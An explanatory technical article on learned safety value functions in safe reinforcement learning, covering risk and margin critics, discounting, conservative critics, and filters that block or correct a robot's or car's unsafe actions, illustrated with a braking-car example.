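# Learned safety value functions for choosing actions and planning recovery in safe reinforcement learning

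## Why does a reinforcement learner need to predict failures before they happen?

A safety critic, also called a learned safety value function, estimates whether a failure will occur later, given a system's current state or a state and a proposed action. It is used in safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error where some errors are unacceptable, such as a robot breaking what it handles or a car hitting a pedestrian. Almost all of the methods behind safety critics come from ordinary reinforcement learning, so this section starts with those methods.

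### States, policies and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. For a car, the state might be its speed and its distance from the next obstacle, and the action might be the position of the pedals. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

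The agent tries to collect a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook by Kevin Murphy, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The discount can also be treated as a 1 − γ chance that the interaction ends at each step, so with γ = 0.99 it lasts roughly 100 steps on average. Rewards and disasters far beyond that range have very little effect on the agent's choices.

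Two functions summarise what a policy can expect. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The Q-function obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′ and over the actions a′ that the policy takes there. The recursion lets the algorithm learn from single steps. After each observed transition, the algorithm moves its estimate of the left side slightly towards the right side, and repeated updates spread information about a late reward back to the states that lead to it. Actor-critic methods learn an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which is a value estimate that helps to improve the actor. A safety critic applies the same method to failures instead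 of rewards.

### Models and planning

None of this requires the agent to know how its environment works. A dynamics model adds that knowledge by predicting the next state from the current state and action. Engineers either derive the model from physics or fit it to data. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with the next action produces a rollout, a predicted sequence of future states. Small errors carry over from one prediction to the next and compound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes how this can push a rollout outside the model's training data, where its predictions get steadily worse.

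Model predictive control (MPC) turns a model into a controller. The planner looks for the sequence of H actions whose rollout has the best score:

score = predicted rewards over H steps + V(last state)

The second term, the terminal value, accounts for everything after the rollout ends at step H. Without it, the planner would ignore anything later. The controller executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state and plans again.

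The simplest way to search for the best action sequence is random shooting, which draws many random sequences, scores them all and picks the best. The cross-entropy method improves on this by sampling repeatedly. It starts with a broad bell-curve distribution over action sequences, draws samples from it and scores them. It then refits the distribution to the best few and samples again, repeating until the sequences are good enough. The method needs no gradients, so it works with a neural-network model that is too complex to optimise by hand.

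When outcomes are random, MPC can choose a poor first action because each plan fixes its later actions before anyone knows which state they will be taken in. In a two-step example from Murphy's book, going down first earns a sure 20. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the second move that earns 30 in one state earns nothing in the other. Any fixed plan that starts with up therefore averages 15, so the planner chooses down. An agent that could see the state before choosing its second move would go up and earn 30 every time. Replanning at every step reduces the problem, but it happens only after the first action has been chosen.

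### A limit on average cost is not a ban on failure

Most work on safe reinforcement learning states the safety requirement as a constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward there is a cost c, for example 1 in a dangerous state and 0 elsewhere, and the policy must keep the expected total cost under a limit L:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ L

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this version's popularity to convenience. The cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so an algorithm can include a weighted cost in the reward and otherwise stay much the same.

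The expectation E is a problem because it makes the limit apply to an average over many episodes, regardless of how the cost is spread. Suppose a controller may let a reactor overheat for 0.1 steps per episode on average. It meets the limit if the reactor overheats for one step in every tenth episode, but also if it overheats for ten steps in a row once in a hundred episodes. The average also runs over starting states, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes, so low costs from easy starts can offset high costs from dangerous ones.

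*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting it on average. Each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right stops the damage. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. The paper compares this with a policy that only has to keep average damage to 5 and goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average 5 units of damage and earn the same average reward, but the second does no damage in a sixth of its episodes and more than 5 units in about a third.

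Stricter formulations exist. A chance constraint caps the probability that a trajectory *ever* enters a failure state, and an almost-sure constraint requires every step to be safe with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that links the chance constraint to the average:

P(at least one failure) ≤ E[number of failing steps]

A cap of 0.01 on the expected number of failing steps keeps the chance of any failure at or below 1%, if later steps are not discounted. But a system that fails in only 1% of episodes can still exceed this cap. If it stays in the failed state for 50 steps each time, its expected count is 0.5. A limit on the expected count can therefore replace a limit on the chance of failure, but it may have to be much stricter than the task requires.

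*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) points out that the expected cost equals the probability of failing when a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discount. Setting the limit on expected cost to zero then forbids failure.

A limit on average harm suits harms that add up, such as wear and energy use, but is poorly suited to irreversible ones.

### Failing while learning

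When the policy has to be safe is a separate question. A policy that is perfectly safe after training may still have crashed thousands of times during it. In a simulator, those crashes waste computing time and little else, but on a physical robot they are the main burden of training. Thananjeyan and colleagues imagine a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. When it tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can resume learning.

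Safety during training is the harder of the two demands because, as Thomas and colleagues observe, an algorithm without a model typically has to run into some violations before it can learn to avoid them. It can avoid those first violations only if it learns about failures from another source, such as a model, old data, or a person who demonstrates them.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) gave their learner a definition of failure and some initial data from the environment, then let it practise avoiding failure inside a learned model. On two simulated tasks, a cart balancing a pole and a walking robot, it failed during training at least a hundred times less often than established safe methods. A low count of training failures does not prove that the finished policy is safe, especially if someone later removes the safeguards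 that kept the count low.

### The car that has not crashed yet

Whichever constraint the designer picks, and whenever it applies, it may be too late to act by the time a failure is visible.

Thomas and colleagues make this precise for deterministic systems. The engineer specifies the failure states. A state is doomed if it is not a failure but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Thomas and colleagues, like several other papers, call such states irrecoverable. The remaining states are safe. Each has at least one action that leads to another safe state, so a good enough policy can stay in safe states forever. These conditions are too strict when the dynamics are random, so Eisele and colleagues instead call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure with probability at least 1 − δ over a finite number of steps.

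An engineer can usually list the failures, such as hitting a wall, falling, or exceeding a maximum temperature. It is much harder to list the states from which failure is unavoidable, because they depend on how the system moves.

A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so it needs 100/10 = 10 m and 2 seconds to stop. If the car is only 8 m from the wall, it can no longer avoid a crash, even though it is undamaged and touching nothing. With the brakes fully on from that moment, it hits the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s.

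Suppose a car's controller acts every 0.1 seconds and rejects an action only if the next state is a collision. At 8 m from an obstacle, it lets the car coast because one step only brings the car to 7 m. It keeps allowing the car to coast until the last metre, where it rejects every action, including braking, because the car can no longer stop in time. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem for a car following another, where a constraint on only the next time step allows a speed at which the brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

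| Distance from wall at 10 m/s | Does coasting one step hit the wall? | Result of full braking from here | Distance minus stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 m | No | Stops 0.5 m short | +0.5 m |
| 9.5 m | No | Hits on the 16th step | −0.5 m |
| 8 m | No | Hits on the 12th step | −2 m |
| 0.5 m | Yes | Hits on the 1st step | −9.5 m |

In the first and most important row, the car is at 10.5 m and can avoid a crash only by braking immediately. If it coasts for even one step, it reaches 9.5 m, where no action can prevent the crash. The crash happens more than a second and a half after the car coasts, so a check that looks only one step ahead detects it too late to prevent it.

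A long enough rollout can reveal a crash before it happens. If we simulate one step of coasting followed by full braking, the collision appears on the 17th step. A shorter rollout can miss the collision. From 8 m, 11 steps of full braking leave the car 2.5 cm short of the wall, and the crash appears only on the 12th. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if it is certain to lead to failure within k steps whatever the controller does. For the car at 8 m, k is 12. At this speed, 20 steps of simulated braking are always enough, because the car either stops or crashes within 2 seconds. Thomas and colleagues base their method on the assumption that some fixed number of steps is enough to expose every state from which failure is unavoidable.

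The rollout also has to contain the right actions. A car that coasts for twenty steps from 15 m away hits the wall too, but it is safe at 15 m because it can still brake. To show that failure is unavoidable from a state, a planner must show that even the best plan from that state fails. Full braking is obviously the best plan for the car, but finding the best plan for a walking robot that is losing its balance is a separate search problem.

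A correct safety critic makes the long rollout unnecessary. In this example it has a simple formula, distance minus stopping distance, shown in the last column of the table. The value is positive where the car can still stop and negative where it cannot, so the controller only needs to check the value one step ahead. Coasting from 10.5 m leads to a value of −0.5, so the controller should reject it. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train a function with this property for systems where no such formula is available. Under the exact solution, a threshold of zero separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable.

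That argument depends on the prediction being correct. A model that assumed the brakes could slow the car at 6 m/s² would predict a stopping distance of 8.3 m and let the car continue to 9.5 m. A critic that was 0.6 m too optimistic would do the same, but would leave no simulated trajectory to inspect afterwards.

Even with a perfect prediction, the controller still has to choose an action. At 10.5 m, it has to either allow the action that the policy proposes or find an alternative, which may require a whole sequence of actions. The designer also has to decide how to train a policy that brakes earlier and so needs fewer corrections.

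## What does a safety critic estimate, and how is it trained?

The car's safety critic is a formula, distance minus stopping distance, so it needs no training. There is no such formula for a robot arm that has to push a block without toppling it, so engineers train a neural network to estimate the danger from experience. They first have to decide which number the network should predict.

### Cost, probability or margin

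The simplest choice is the expected cumulative cost. It obeys the Bellman equation with a cost c(s), 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, in place of the reward:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

A constrained Markov decision process limits this quantity, which keeps accumulating after a failure begins. With γ = 0.99, an action with a 1% chance of causing a permanent failure on the next step therefore scores 0.99, the same as an action certain to cause a one-step failure then.

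A risk critic stops counting at the first failure:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Thananjeyan and colleagues train this version. In a failure state the factor 1 − c is zero, so later events add nothing to the total and Q cannot exceed 1. Q is therefore a discounted probability of failure, in which later failures count for less. The two actions above now score 0.0099 and 0.99.

Both equations need only a yes-or-no signal for failure. The safety margin value needs a graded one. Let g(s) be the margin in state s, such as the distance to the wall in metres, with negative numbers for failure states. The value is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

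V(s) = min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest later margin. For the car, V is distance minus stopping distance. The equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can avoid failure. Its classical solvers divide the state space into a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at roughly six variables, fewer than the number of joints in many robot arms.

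The graded signal takes more work to design, because the engineer has to specify how close a robot is to falling as well as whether it has fallen. But the critic learns from every step, including those in episodes where nothing goes wrong.

### Why the margin equation needs a discount

The margin equation has too many solutions. For a car parked 1 m from the wall, the next state is the same as the current one, so the equation becomes V = min(1, V). The correct value, 1, satisfies this, but so does −5. A network that starts with an estimate of −5 will never correct it, because both sides of the equation are already equal.

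The missing property is called contraction. An update is a contraction if it shrinks the gap between any two estimates by at least a fixed proportion, so that every starting point leads to the same answer. The updates for cumulative cost and risk are contractions whenever γ is below 1. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a contraction for the margin by adding a discount:

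V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

Here too the discount acts like a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends, in which case the margin at that moment is final. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, each update now removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate moves from −5 to −4.4, then to −3.86, and on towards 1. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, and then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

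Discounting can make a state look safe even when failure is certain. Suppose the margin is 1 until the failure and −1 afterwards. If failure is certain in k steps, the state's true value is −1, but the discounted equation gives 1 − 2γᵏ. This is negative only when γᵏ is above one half, so the state is marked unsafe only up to 6 steps before the failure when γ = 0.9 and up to 68 steps when γ = 0.99. In a deterministic system, the exact solution of the discounted equation never underestimates the true value.

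Raising γ towards 1 during training reduces the error but slows learning, since an update with γ = 0.99 is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the gap between the critic's current estimate and the one it is converging to. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object to using one parameter to control both stability and accuracy. They also point out that one-step updates carry information about a failure back only one step at a time. Their method follows a recorded trajectory for a random number of steps and takes the worst safety signal along it. It then adds the critic's own estimate at the end, with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this located the boundary of the safe set and estimated the margin more accurately than one-step learning did. To produce their reference labels, they assumed that a robot still upright at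 the end of an episode would have stayed upright.

Solanki and colleagues replace the minimum with a discounted sum of a score that is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it. Every weight in the sum is positive, so the sum is negative exactly when the trajectory enters the failure set, whatever the discount. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a different discounted equation with the same aim. The exact sign may still be of limited use to a learned critic, because a neural network's ordinary error can easily be larger than the contribution of a distant failure. With γ = 0.95, a failure 100 steps away contributes 0.6% of its full weight to the sum.

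### The current policy or the best one

In the equations for cost and risk, the next action a′ comes from the current policy, while in the margin equation it is the best action. These choices are customary but not mathematically necessary. A risk critic can use the action with the lowest risk at each step, and Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, solve the discounted margin equation for a given policy. As they note, the states that a given policy keeps safe always lie inside the largest possible safe set. If the policy is poor, these states may be a small part of that set.

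The table illustrates the difference using the risk of the car's two actions at 10.5 m from the wall, where only immediate braking prevents a crash. Here γ = 0.95.

| Action at 10.5 m | Risk if the car coasts ever after | Risk if the car then does its best |
|---|---|---|
| Coast for one step | 0.57 (crash on the 11th step) | 0.42 (crash on the 17th step) |
| Brake for one step | 0.54 (crash on the 12th step) | 0 (no crash) |

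With a threshold of 0.3, a critic trained on the coasting policy rejects both coasting and braking. Its estimates are correct for that policy, which will crash whatever the car does in the next tenth of a second, but they are little help in choosing an action. The critic for the best policy rejects coasting and accepts braking.

If a critic estimates a policy's own risk, the states that fall below a given threshold depend on that policy. As the policy improves, the same threshold allows states that used to be too dangerous, and the critic has to be updated with each change. A threshold of zero on the safety margin value marks a boundary that depends only on the physics and the definition of failure, so the same critic can be used with any task policy. However, this boundary assumes that the system takes the best actions, so a car with a margin of half a metre is safe only if something makes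 it brake.

Even this boundary becomes less exact when the critic is learned. Sue and colleagues use a critic that is a discounted sum of rewards, with an exact threshold of zero. Discounting can give a positive value to a state from which failure is certain. For example, if each safe step earns 1, failure carries a fixed penalty of 100, and γ = 0.99, a state from which the system is certain to fail on the 100th step has a value of about +26. Sue and colleagues correct for this by increasing the penalty over the episode by exactly the factor that discounting removes, so in the exact solution every state that leads to certain failure has a negative value. For the trained network, they tune the threshold. In a simulated car that had to steer around a forbidden zone, a search over settings gave a threshold of 67.38, and every test episode with it was safe.

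### How many steps of warning

A risk critic's discount factor γ and threshold ε together determine how early it warns of a failure. If failure is certain in k steps, the recursion multiplies the final risk of 1 by γ once per step, so the current risk is γᵏ. The critic triggers a warning when this risk exceeds ε. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, a failure five steps away has a risk of 0.33 and triggers a warning, while one six steps away has a risk of 0.26 and does not. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, the warning comes two steps before failure.

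Applied to the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues used with their model-free recovery policy, the same calculation gives:

| Task | γ | Threshold | Warning of a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Navigation, second layout | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Lifting a block from among others | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps |
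| The same, with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Maze seen through images | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps |
| Surgical robot seen through images | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

These short warnings can be enough in the two navigation layouts, where the agent's commands set its velocity directly and it can turn back almost at once. They would come too late for the car at 10 m/s, because a warning has to cover the whole time between the last chance to act and the failure. If the car coasts at 10.5 m, it crashes 17 steps later even if it then brakes fully, so a threshold of 0.3 catches the mistake in time only if γ¹⁷ is above 0.3, which requires γ above 0.93.

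The warning is even shorter when failure is uncertain. If a failure five steps away has a 50% chance of happening, its estimated risk is 0.16, and the alarm doesn't trigger until two steps before it. The estimate also doesn't separate how likely a failure is from how soon it would happen. With γ = 0.8, a risk of 0.33 can mean certain failure in five steps or a 41% chance of failure on the next step. Some methods avoid this by training a classifier to predict whether failure will occur within a fixed number of steps.

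A very high γ would seem to solve the problem, but it raises the risk of safe states too. Suppose a clumsy policy has a 1% chance of failing at every step, wherever it is. Its background risk R satisfies

R = γ (0.01 + 0.99 R)

With γ = 0.8, the background is 0.04, and a certain failure five steps away stands out at 0.33. With γ = 0.99, the background is 0.50 and the certain failure is at 0.95, so a threshold of 0.3 would reject every state. The estimate is correct, because the policy will eventually fail, but it no longer shows where the danger is. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this when they plotted their critics for the navigation tasks. A higher γ made the estimated risk rise more gradually towards an obstacle, and with the highest γ it spread so far that safe and unsafe states were difficult to tell apart.

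The safety margin value does not have this problem, because it assumes the best actions and so does not count future mistakes. A γ close to 1 makes its boundary sharper. In both cases, a designer can measure the warning time after training. Chen and colleagues divide the time from the critic's first alarm to the failure by the time from the start of the episode to the failure.

### Learning from rare failures

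A competent policy rarely fails, so its own experience gives a safety critic few failures to learn from. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore collected failures beforehand. For the navigation tasks, they put the agent in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block-lifting tasks, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements near the block, which made it more likely to knock something over. These failures are real, but a person can supervise them and choose when they happen.

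The block-lifting dataset held 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained a failure state. Performance fell sharply when Thananjeyan and colleagues skipped training both the critic and the recovery policy on this data. It fell much less when they trained both on the data and then froze them. A dataset of 1,000 transitions was still enough for good performance. If failures were equally common in that smaller dataset, the critic learned from about 18 of them.

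At that proportion, a randomly drawn training batch of 256 transitions has fewer than five failures. Balanced sampling draws failures more often, for instance until they fill half of each batch. This is harmless for transitions that start in a failure state, where the correct risk is always 1. For transitions that lead into a failure, it can bias the estimate if outcomes are random. If an action fails one time in ten but the batches contain its failures and successes equally often, the critic learns a risk of one in two. Giving the extra samples less weight in the loss removes this bias. Without that correction, the critic is more pessimistic, which may be desirable, but its output is no longer a probability and the warning times above do not apply.

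Sue and colleagues stop training episodes as soon as the system fails, so the ordinary updates never adjust the value of a failure state. They add a separate loss term that trains the critic to give known failure states the correct negative value.

Errors in the critic also do more harm than their average size suggests. Because a recovery policy seeks the action with the lowest predicted risk, it tends to choose actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train two critics and use the larger of the two risks, so the risk is underestimated only if both critics underestimate it. For the task reward, they instead use the smaller of two estimates.

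### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the pessimism into the loss itself. Their agent gets only a binary failure signal, each failure ends the episode, and the aim is to keep the probability of failure per episode below a limit χ throughout training. They train the critic to minimise

α ( average Q over actions in the data − average Q over the current policy's actions ) + ½ average (Q − target)²

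The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the last term is ordinary critic training. The term with α lowers the predicted risk of actions the agent has tried and raises it for actions the policy now favours. This term comes from conservative Q-learning, which learns from a fixed dataset and deliberately underestimates rewards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the term's sign to overestimate risk.

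If the critic were a simple table with one entry for each state and action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero would give

Q = target + α ( π/β − 1 )

Here π is the probability that the current policy picks the action, and β is how often the data contains it in that state. With the paper's value of α = 0.5, the critic's risk estimate is 0.5 above its target for an action that the policy picks twice as often as the data does, and 0.25 below its target for one picked half as often. The shift is zero when the policy matches the data. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the shift is never negative, so the critic is pessimistic about the policy as a whole. It can still be optimistic about a single action, which matters because the agent has to accept or reject actions individually.

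The agent uses the critic in two places. When it acts, it draws actions from its policy and looks for one whose risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and no recent failures, the limit is 0.0003, which is very strict for a neural network's output. If none of 100 sampled actions qualifies, the implementation takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The policy update penalizes estimated risk and keeps the new policy close to the old one by placing a limit δ on their KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

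The main theorem bounds the new policy's probability of failure. With high probability,

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The term ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and it shrinks as the agent collects more data. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk of changing the policy, so a more pessimistic critic lowers the bound. ε_C is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's actions change the expected risk. The last term raises the bound as the policy changes more, because the critic describes the old policy and the new one may visit other states.

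The proof assumes that every executed action passes the test against ε. The 100-draw limit breaks this assumption, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. Because ε_C is unknown before the update, they use its worst-case value, 2. The overestimate Δ must then exceed 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ) to bring the bound down to χ. With their settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this threshold is 28, but Δ cannot be that large because the critic's output cannot exceed 1. The theorem shows whether each quantity raises or lowers the bound, but in its worst-case form it does not cover the experiments.

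Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks: steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, two block-pushing tasks for a robot arm, and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed penalty for failing, a standard constrained method, and a safety critic made of 20 networks. Their method cut the failure rate by up to 50% relative to earlier safe-exploration methods, with comparable or better task rewards. The constrained method and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures, but took longer to get there. Each result is an average over four runs.

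Failures occurred even with χ = 0, mostly in the early episodes. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate was below the chosen limit. Adding 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe states at the start reduced failures further in the car task.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the pessimism. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, although under the table formula the shift would be a hundred times larger at α = 5 than at α = 0.05. They report no run with α = 0, which would have separated the effect of the pessimistic term from the effect of having a critic that rejects actions.

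### States or state-action pairs, and whose Q-function

The critics in this section take either a state, V(s), or a state and an action, Q(s, a). Thananjeyan and colleagues considered the simpler V(s) but chose Q(s, a), because with V(s) recovery can start only after the system has reached a dangerous state, while Q(s, a) can be used to reject the action that would lead there. With a dynamics model, V(s) can also be used to reject such actions by checking the value one step ahead, as in the car example. Without a model, the critic has to learn about actions as well as states, and it will have no data for many actions.

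Designers must also choose which policy's Q-function the critic learns. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the policy that runs, including its recoveries. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a policy that acts at random. They run it in a simulated room full of pillars, learn its Q-function for collisions, and then train a recovery policy to keep that Q-function low. The robot learns its task only after this, and the critic determines when the recovery policy takes over.

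They compared this critic, the Q-function of a random policy, with two others in the same environment. One was the Q-function of a recovery policy trained directly to minimise collisions. The other was the distance to the nearest pillar, which they calculated from information that a robot would not normally have. The random policy's Q-function gave the most reward and the fewest collisions, followed by the distance and then the recovery policy's Q-function.

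The most competent policy produces the worst critic. Wang and colleagues point to maps of the three critics, in which the random policy's risk falls off evenly in every direction away from a pillar, while the recovery policy's risk is irregular. Another plausible reason is that a policy good at avoiding collisions has a low risk almost everywhere, so its Q-function is nearly flat until very close to a pillar, and an alarm based on it comes late. Such an alarm also leaves no room for mistakes by the recovery policy. A random policy collides often enough to supply plenty of data, and its clumsiness adds a safety margin.

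Wang and colleagues think the distance came second because it ignores the robot's action. It also ignores the robot's speed, which a proper state value would include, so the result is weak evidence about state-only critics in general. The comparison comes from a single environment, which suits random exploration because a robot wandering among pillars will sometimes miss them. A walking robot that moved its joints at random would fall over from almost any starting position. The Q-function of that random policy would be close to its maximum nearly everywhere, and no threshold could separate the states that a good controller can rescue from those it cannot.

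## How does a safety critic block or correct a single action?

A safety filter uses a trained critic to estimate the risk of each action the policy proposes. If the estimate is above a limit, the filter executes a different action. The filters in this section choose the replacement without planning ahead, so they rely entirely on the critic to account for future risk.

Suppose a car's policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². The car can do anything from −5 m/s² (full braking) to +2 m/s², the limit on risk is 0.25, and the critic's estimate in this state follows an invented formula:

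risk = 0.35 + 0.05 × acceleration

The proposed action has a risk of 0.40, so the filter has to replace it.

| Filter | What happens | Executed action | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The car executes the proposal | +1 m/s² | 0.40 |
| Resampling | The policy draws again: 0, −1, then −3 | −3 m/s² | 0.20 |
| Switching | A recovery policy takes over and brakes fully | −5 m/s² | 0.10 |
| Smallest correction | The filter moves the proposal just far enough to meet the limit | −2 m/s² | 0.25 |

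Resampling works only if the policy sometimes proposes a safe action. If 2% of its draws are safe, 100 draws have an 87% chance of including at least one safe action. Switching to a recovery policy doesn't have this requirement, but it ignores the task while the recovery policy is in control. Making the smallest correction interferes least with the task, but it leaves no safety margin, so the executed action exceeds the limit if the critic's estimate is even slightly too low.

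### Resampling with Safety Q-functions for RL

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL), a method built around resampling. SQRL assumes that a robot can practise where failure is tolerable, such as in a simulator or at low speed, before it learns a task where failure is serious.

In this first phase, pretraining, the robot learns an easier task and trains a risk critic. It learns the task with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards random behaviour as well as success, so the robot tries many different actions. While collecting data for the critic, the robot looks for actions whose estimated risk is just below the limit, because these are the best test of whether the critic has put the boundary between safe and unsafe actions in the right place.

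Srinivasan and colleagues also had to choose which policy's risk the critic should estimate. Data from the whole training run would include early, unsafe policies, and a cautious action would look dangerous because of the unsafe actions that followed it. To estimate the filtered policy's risk instead, they trained the critic on recent episodes in which the filter was on. But early in training the critic rejected most actions, including safe ones, so they drew the next action in the Bellman target from the unfiltered policy. The resulting critic is closer to an estimate of the unfiltered policy's risk.

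In the second phase, fine-tuning, the robot learns the harder task. At each step it draws several actions from its policy, discards those whose risk is above the limit and picks one of the rest, favouring those the policy makes more probable. If every action is above the limit, it executes the one with the lowest risk. These lowest-risk actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode. The policy's loss also includes a penalty on risk, so the policy gradually proposes fewer actions above the limit.

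They tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- **Navigation.** An agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It fell in about 1% of the time during fine-tuning.
- **Walking.** A four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and ordinary soft actor-critic fell about three times as often.
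- **Turning a cube.** A five-fingered hand learned quarter turns and then had to turn the cube an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but soft actor-critic got better at the task.

In the navigation task, the agent took the long way round with a risk limit of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a limit of 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the limit as a maximum probability of failure, but the critic's output is discounted. With the discount factor they used for this task, γ = 0.65, a failure certain to happen in four steps has a risk of only 0.18, so a limit of 0.2 allows the action.

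They also prove that every policy in fine-tuning stays below the limit if the critic is exact and pretraining covered every state and action that comes up later. The proof also assumes that every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state. This assumption doesn't hold for a car moving at 10 m/s towards a wall half a metre away, because no action can prevent a crash.

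### Penalising risk in the policy's loss

The penalty in SQRL's fine-tuning is an example of a Lagrangian method. The policy maximises

average of [ Q_reward(s, a) − λ ( Q_risk(s, a) − ε ) ]

where ε is the limit and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets how much reward a unit of risk costs. After each update, the algorithm raises λ if the average risk is above ε and lowers it if the risk is below, but never takes it below zero. With λ = 10, accelerating at +1 in the car example costs 1.5 more than braking at −2. The policy will learn to brake unless accelerating earns at least 1.5 more reward.

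This penalty can't stop the car from executing the action with a risk of 0.40. It only makes that action less likely after later updates. A Lagrangian method used alone therefore allows failures during training.

The multiplier λ also tends to overshoot. It keeps rising while the risk is above the limit, so it peaks just as the policy becomes safe enough. The policy then gets too cautious, λ falls, and the risk rises again. With the usual update, a high learning rate causes oscillation and a low one slows convergence, according to the benchmark paper *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced the oscillation by making λ respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*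 (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation than earlier versions.

A biased critic can do more harm through the Lagrange multiplier λ than through the policy's gradient. If the critic underestimates every risk by the same amount, it still ranks the actions correctly, but λ settles too low. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports a bias large enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy. It therefore sets λ from the actual cost of each training episode and uses the critic only for the gradient.

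### Switching to a safe policy

Sue and colleagues use the switching rule with a critic that gives safer actions higher values. The system takes the task policy's action if its safety value is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest safety value. Thananjeyan and colleagues' system also switches, but to a separately trained recovery policy.

On the simulated car that had to steer around a forbidden zone, Sue and colleagues measured how much reward safety cost:

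| Method | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without a filter | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Task policy with the switching filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty for failure | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter earned more reward than the other methods that were always safe, but far less than the unfiltered policy, whose shortest route went through the forbidden zone. The filter also worked with task policies it had not been trained with. It kept a random policy safe in every episode, and its worst result was 98.8% of episodes safe.

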